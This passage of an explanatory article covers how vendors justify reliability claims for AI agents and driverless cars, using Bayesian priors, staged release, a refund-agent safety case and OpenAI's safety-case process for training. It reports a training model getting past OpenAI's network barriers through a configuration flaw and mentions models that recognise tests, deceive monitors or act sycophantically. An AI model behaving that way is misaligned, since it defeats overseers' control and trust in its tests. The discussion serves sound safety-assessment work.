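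The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the design target, since that is the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch. If ε is the target rate, p the human rate and n the number of miles driven without a death, the confidence afterwards is

0.9 × e^(−εn) / (0.9 × e^(−εn) + 0.1 × e^(−pn))

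Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.1 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.05)) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles

The classical answer, from the rule of three, is 275 million. The same formula works for other starting beliefs.

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
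| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at about 50% needs roughly the classical mileage, and a sceptic needs far more. Someone who starts at 95% needs no miles at all, which shows how much the result depends on the engineers' belief. (The classical and Bayesian 95% also differ in meaning, because only the Bayesian one is a probability that the car is safe enough.)

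The method has two drawbacks. No number of miles can support a rate better than the design target, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in one. And after a single death, the method requires nearly 1.6 billion miles with the same 90% starting belief, compared with about 435 million on the classical calculation. The least favourable prior is then one in which a car that meets its target is close to perfect, so a death almost certainly means that this car doesn't meet it.

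The customer-service vendor could use the same calculation for disclosed addresses. If it were already 90% confident that the agent discloses an address less than once in 100 million conversations, it would need about 8.3 million conversations without a disclosure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10 million. With the rule of three, it would need 30 million.

The vendor still has to justify the 90% figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests looking at how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. Simulations without failures can raise the figure. But serious faults in expensive, heavily checked projects are a reason for modesty. Bishop and colleagues point out that early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to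 start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

The best source of prior confidence in a machine-learning system is often a simple safety subsystem around it, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can check the subsystem with conventional methods, which they can't do for the learned part.

### Staged release

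Companies often release a system to a few users, watch it, and then expand. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping confidence and have worked out how fast the expansion can go. They ask how much further use a company can allow before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit, rather than estimating a failure rate.

Their starting belief is a probability that the system contains no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does contain one, they assume the worst about the failure rate. The amount of future use they can support is a multiple of the safe use so far, and the table shows how high the starting belief must be for each multiple.

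| Future use, as a multiple of past safe use | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Littlewood and Strigini gave a system only an even chance of repeating its safe record when they assumed no prior opinion about it. A starting belief of 67% raises that chance to 90%. For use far beyond the record, the starting belief must be almost as high as the confidence the company wants, so the record contributes very little.

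In one example, a company is 80% confident in its car and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap at each expansion. That permits three times the past use.

| Month | Cars | Safe use by the end, in car-months | Further use this permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

After the third month, the company could run its nine cars for another 4.3 months before reaching the limit.

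Growth uses up the permitted amount quickly. If the permitted future use is five times the past safe use, a fleet of constant size that has run safely for a year can run for five more. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time. The first year's use plus five times that amount is a sixfold total, which takes √6, or 2.45, times as long to reach, so the fleet can run for another 1.45 years. If the customer-service agent handles 10 million conversations safely in ten days and then moves from one million to 10 million a day, it will reach the 50 million it may handle next in five days.

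The first people exposed to the system bear the most risk. In the first month there is no record, so the calculated upper limit on the chance of a mishap is 20%, all of it on one car. In the second month the limit is 10% across three cars, or about 3% each. The evidence in this example doesn't rule out a 20% chance of a crash, though nobody would start a trial expecting a risk that high. Other road users bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. A company can make the early stages safer by having a person approve each action, as Doctronic's doctors did, but the record then reflects the performance of the system and the person together.

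Like any argument from production use, the calculation assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same and that somebody would notice a mishap. Early on, one test car can't sample every region where a fleet will operate. A single mishap reduces the calculated confidence to zero, because it proves the system has a fault.

Hardly anyone could believe that a language model has no faults. Bishop and colleagues consider that belief plausible for a simple machine in a controlled place, such as a self-driving truck in a mine, but not for a car on public roads. For complex systems, they instead use the belief that the failure rate is very low, which works for a while. In the example above, the company is 80% confident of at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Over the first million kilometres, that rate adds only about 1% to the risk, so treating it as zero makes little difference.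 As use grows, the company needs better evidence or a more elaborate calculation.

### A safety case for a refund agent

The calculations above cover a single number, but a company usually has to defend several claims at once, with evidence that no formula can combine. To do this, engineers write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to aircraft, railways, cars and other fields.

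Suppose a small clothing retailer's AI agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and pays 250 refunds averaging $40, or $10,000 in total. The vendor claims that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 will end in a wrong refund over the next three months, and that wrong refunds can never cost the retailer more than $15,000 in a day.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $200, and no day's refunds exceed $15,000 | The payment service enforces both limits; engineers tested every amount and reviewed the code | Another route to the payment system; an employee who raises the limit |
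| Within those limits, fewer than one conversation in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund | 10,000 clean tests drawn from real conversations; a grader that caught at least half of the failures planted in a trial | Tests that are near-copies of one another; an agent that recognises tests |
| The agent in use is the one the vendor tested | A release log, and a rule that blocks untested versions | The model's supplier changes it without telling anyone |
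| The vendor would notice a rise in wrong refunds and could stop the agent | Staff check 200 random refunds a week and practise shutting the agent down | Staff misread the refund policy in the same way as the people who wrote the tests |

The payment service rejects any refund above a set limit, and the test results apply to refunds below it. With a grader that catches half of failures, 10,000 tests with no detected failures put the rate of wrong refunds below 0.06%, which is under the claimed 0.1%. The release log shows that the tested agent is the one in use. If the agent got worse and 2% of its refunds were wrong, a weekly sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one wrong refund.

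The vendor can use each doubt in the last column to decide what to do next. For example, it could search for other software that can issue refunds, and give the staff who check refunds the original policy instead of the testers' summary.

### Limits outside the model

The limit on refunds is the strongest part of this case because the payment service enforces it. The service compares the refund amount with $200, regardless of what the shopper wrote or the model decided. If the vendor had only written "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions, the limit would depend on the model obeying it. Even a very long run of clean tests would then reveal little about what would happen if a shopper found wording that defeats the instruction.

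Engineers can also check such a limit completely. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes software that puts a system into a safe state under certain conditions. If only a few million inputs meet those conditions, testers can try them all. Ashmore's test system ran 320 cases a second on one processor core. A refund of up to $10,000 has a million possible values in cents, and testing them all at that speed would take less than an hour. The daily limit depends on sequences of refunds, and there are too many of those to test, but the code that adds up the refunds is short enough for engineers to analyse.

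Driverless cars rarely allow such a clean separation. A car's safety monitor has to detect dangers in traffic that can be subtle, and Bishop and colleagues note that nobody can assess a monitor's effectiveness separately from the car it monitors. A monitor that works well with one car may miss the mistakes another car makes.

A refund limit doesn't stop wrong refunds of $40, and it makes a customer who returns a $900 coat wait for a person. The limit may also be the wrong size. It can't prevent the agent from disclosing addresses, but the vendor could have the order system release only the logged-in shopper's records, so that the agent never receives a stranger's address. The risk then moves to the login system, where a thief with a stolen password could still get in.

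OpenAI has built a limit of this kind for its own research. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. The article also reports that on September 20, 2026, a model in training used a configuration flaw to get past OpenAI's network barriers and reach part of the internet. A reliability claim that depends on an outside limit therefore needs evidence that nothing can bypass that limit.

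### Safety cases for AI in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) noted that no leading AI company had yet published a safety case. Much of the early work on safety cases came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which announced in August 2024 that it would sketch them for models more advanced than any that then existed. That November it published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, and in May 2025 it published an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse.

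AISI also uses safety cases to look for weaknesses, and a case doesn't have to succeed to be useful for this. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, its staff sketch a safety case for a set of controls to find where the argument would fail as models improve, then build tests for the abilities that would make it fail.

Safety cases for advanced AI rely on three kinds of argument, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists as inability, control and alignment:

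- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. Example: the agent has no access to other shoppers' addresses.
- **Control:** safeguards would stop the model if it tried. Example: the payment service rejects a $5,000 refund.
- **Alignment:** the model wouldn't try. Example: the agent refuses to help a shopper who admits to fraud.

Inability arguments weaken as models become more capable, and alignment arguments are harder to support when models can recognise tests. Some researchers therefore assume the model is misaligned and rely on the other two kinds of argument.

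OpenAI took up the idea after a July 2026 hack involving its models and the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any leading model starts or continues reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

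The procedure has several features that would suit a much smaller vendor. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes them:

1. The training team writes the case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the case. Any one of them can stop the run.
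4. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes the wider process, in which a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more systems, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more.

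This is a staged release, but it has no published numbers like those in Bishop and colleagues' tables. The reviews can affect release decisions, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it fell short of the company's safety standards.

### Criticisms and replies

**People write safety cases to persuade.** The team that wants to release a system usually writes its safety case, and can leave out whatever doesn't support release. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm companies' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

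Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence. Before building the system, its writers list what could go wrong, and they keep the document up to date until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues also criticize most AI safety cases, which start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, not because it survived its tests. By that standard, the refund limit belongs in a safety case more clearly than the 10,000 tests do.

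OpenAI's written dissent is a more direct remedy. It resembles a "risk case", an argument that a system is unsafe, which other researchers have proposed reviewing alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that a written dissent does harm, and producing one requires few resources. Its weakness is that the author also works for OpenAI.

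**Nobody can put a number on how much confidence a safety case justifies.** Most AI safety cases describe likelihood in words, so a reader can't tell whether "sufficiently unlikely" means one in 100 or one in a million. Multiplying probability by severity doesn't help with the worst outcomes, because any chance of unlimited harm gives an unlimited risk. British safety law avoids the calculation by requiring companies to reduce risks until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule is workable, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever estimates the costs.

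Ashmore replies that even rough numbers improve decisions. In his example, a system fails if one critical part breaks, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. The critical part has a one in 100,000 chance of breaking, and the backup has a one in 100 chance of failing. Engineers who assume that the software almost never fails will spend their money on the critical part. But if the software also has a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both it and the backup fail is one in 10,000. That is ten times the chance that the critical part breaks, so the engineers should work on the software or its backup instead.

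**The assumptions can fail together.** The one-in-10,000 figure is correct only if the software and its backup fail independently. If the same conditions disable both, the probability could be as high as one in 100. OpenAI's layers of protection have the same weakness. The company says that if one layer fails, others can prevent or limit the harm, but a model that deceives its monitor might also have passed its alignment tests by deception.

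For the refund agent, the tests, the grader and the weekly checks all depend on somebody's reading of the refund policy. If that reading is wrong, all three will miss the resulting errors. A cautious assessor can allow for this by adding up the chances that each sub-claim is false. If each of the four sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 20%, however the errors are related. With layers of protection, though, the assessor can safely rely only on the best single layer unless there is evidence that the layers fail independently. That is a reason to use layers that work in different ways, such as a limit in the payment system and a person who reads the conversations.

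**The list of dangers may be incomplete.** In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports OpenAI's guidelines but worries that they rely on listing risks. He doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues note that some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and so leave out harms like sycophancy. A company could therefore write a strong case of this kind for a model as sycophantic as the GPT-4o update.

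### Matching claims to evidence

The evidence a vendor needs depends on which kind of claim it makes. The examples below all concern the customer-service agent.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Average performance:** the agent handles at least 97% of refund requests correctly | A few hundred or more independent tests drawn from real conversations, with a grader whose error rate the vendor has measured | A high coverage figure, or thousands of variants of a few templates |
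| **A rare failure:** it discloses an address less than once in 10 million conversations | About 30 million conversations without a disclosure, if the vendor would have noticed one; fewer if strong design evidence justifies a favourable prior | 10,000 clean tests, or a forecast from a small sample that nobody has checked |
| **A catastrophic failure:** it can't pay out more than $15,000 in a day | A limit enforced outside the model, complete tests or analysis of that limit, and a search for ways around it | Any affordable number of tests of the agent, or a long record without such a loss |
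| **Improvement over people:** it makes fewer wrong refunds than human staff | Both handle similar requests, and the same reviewers judge the results without knowing who handled which | The agent's record alone, or a comparison in which staff get the harder cases |
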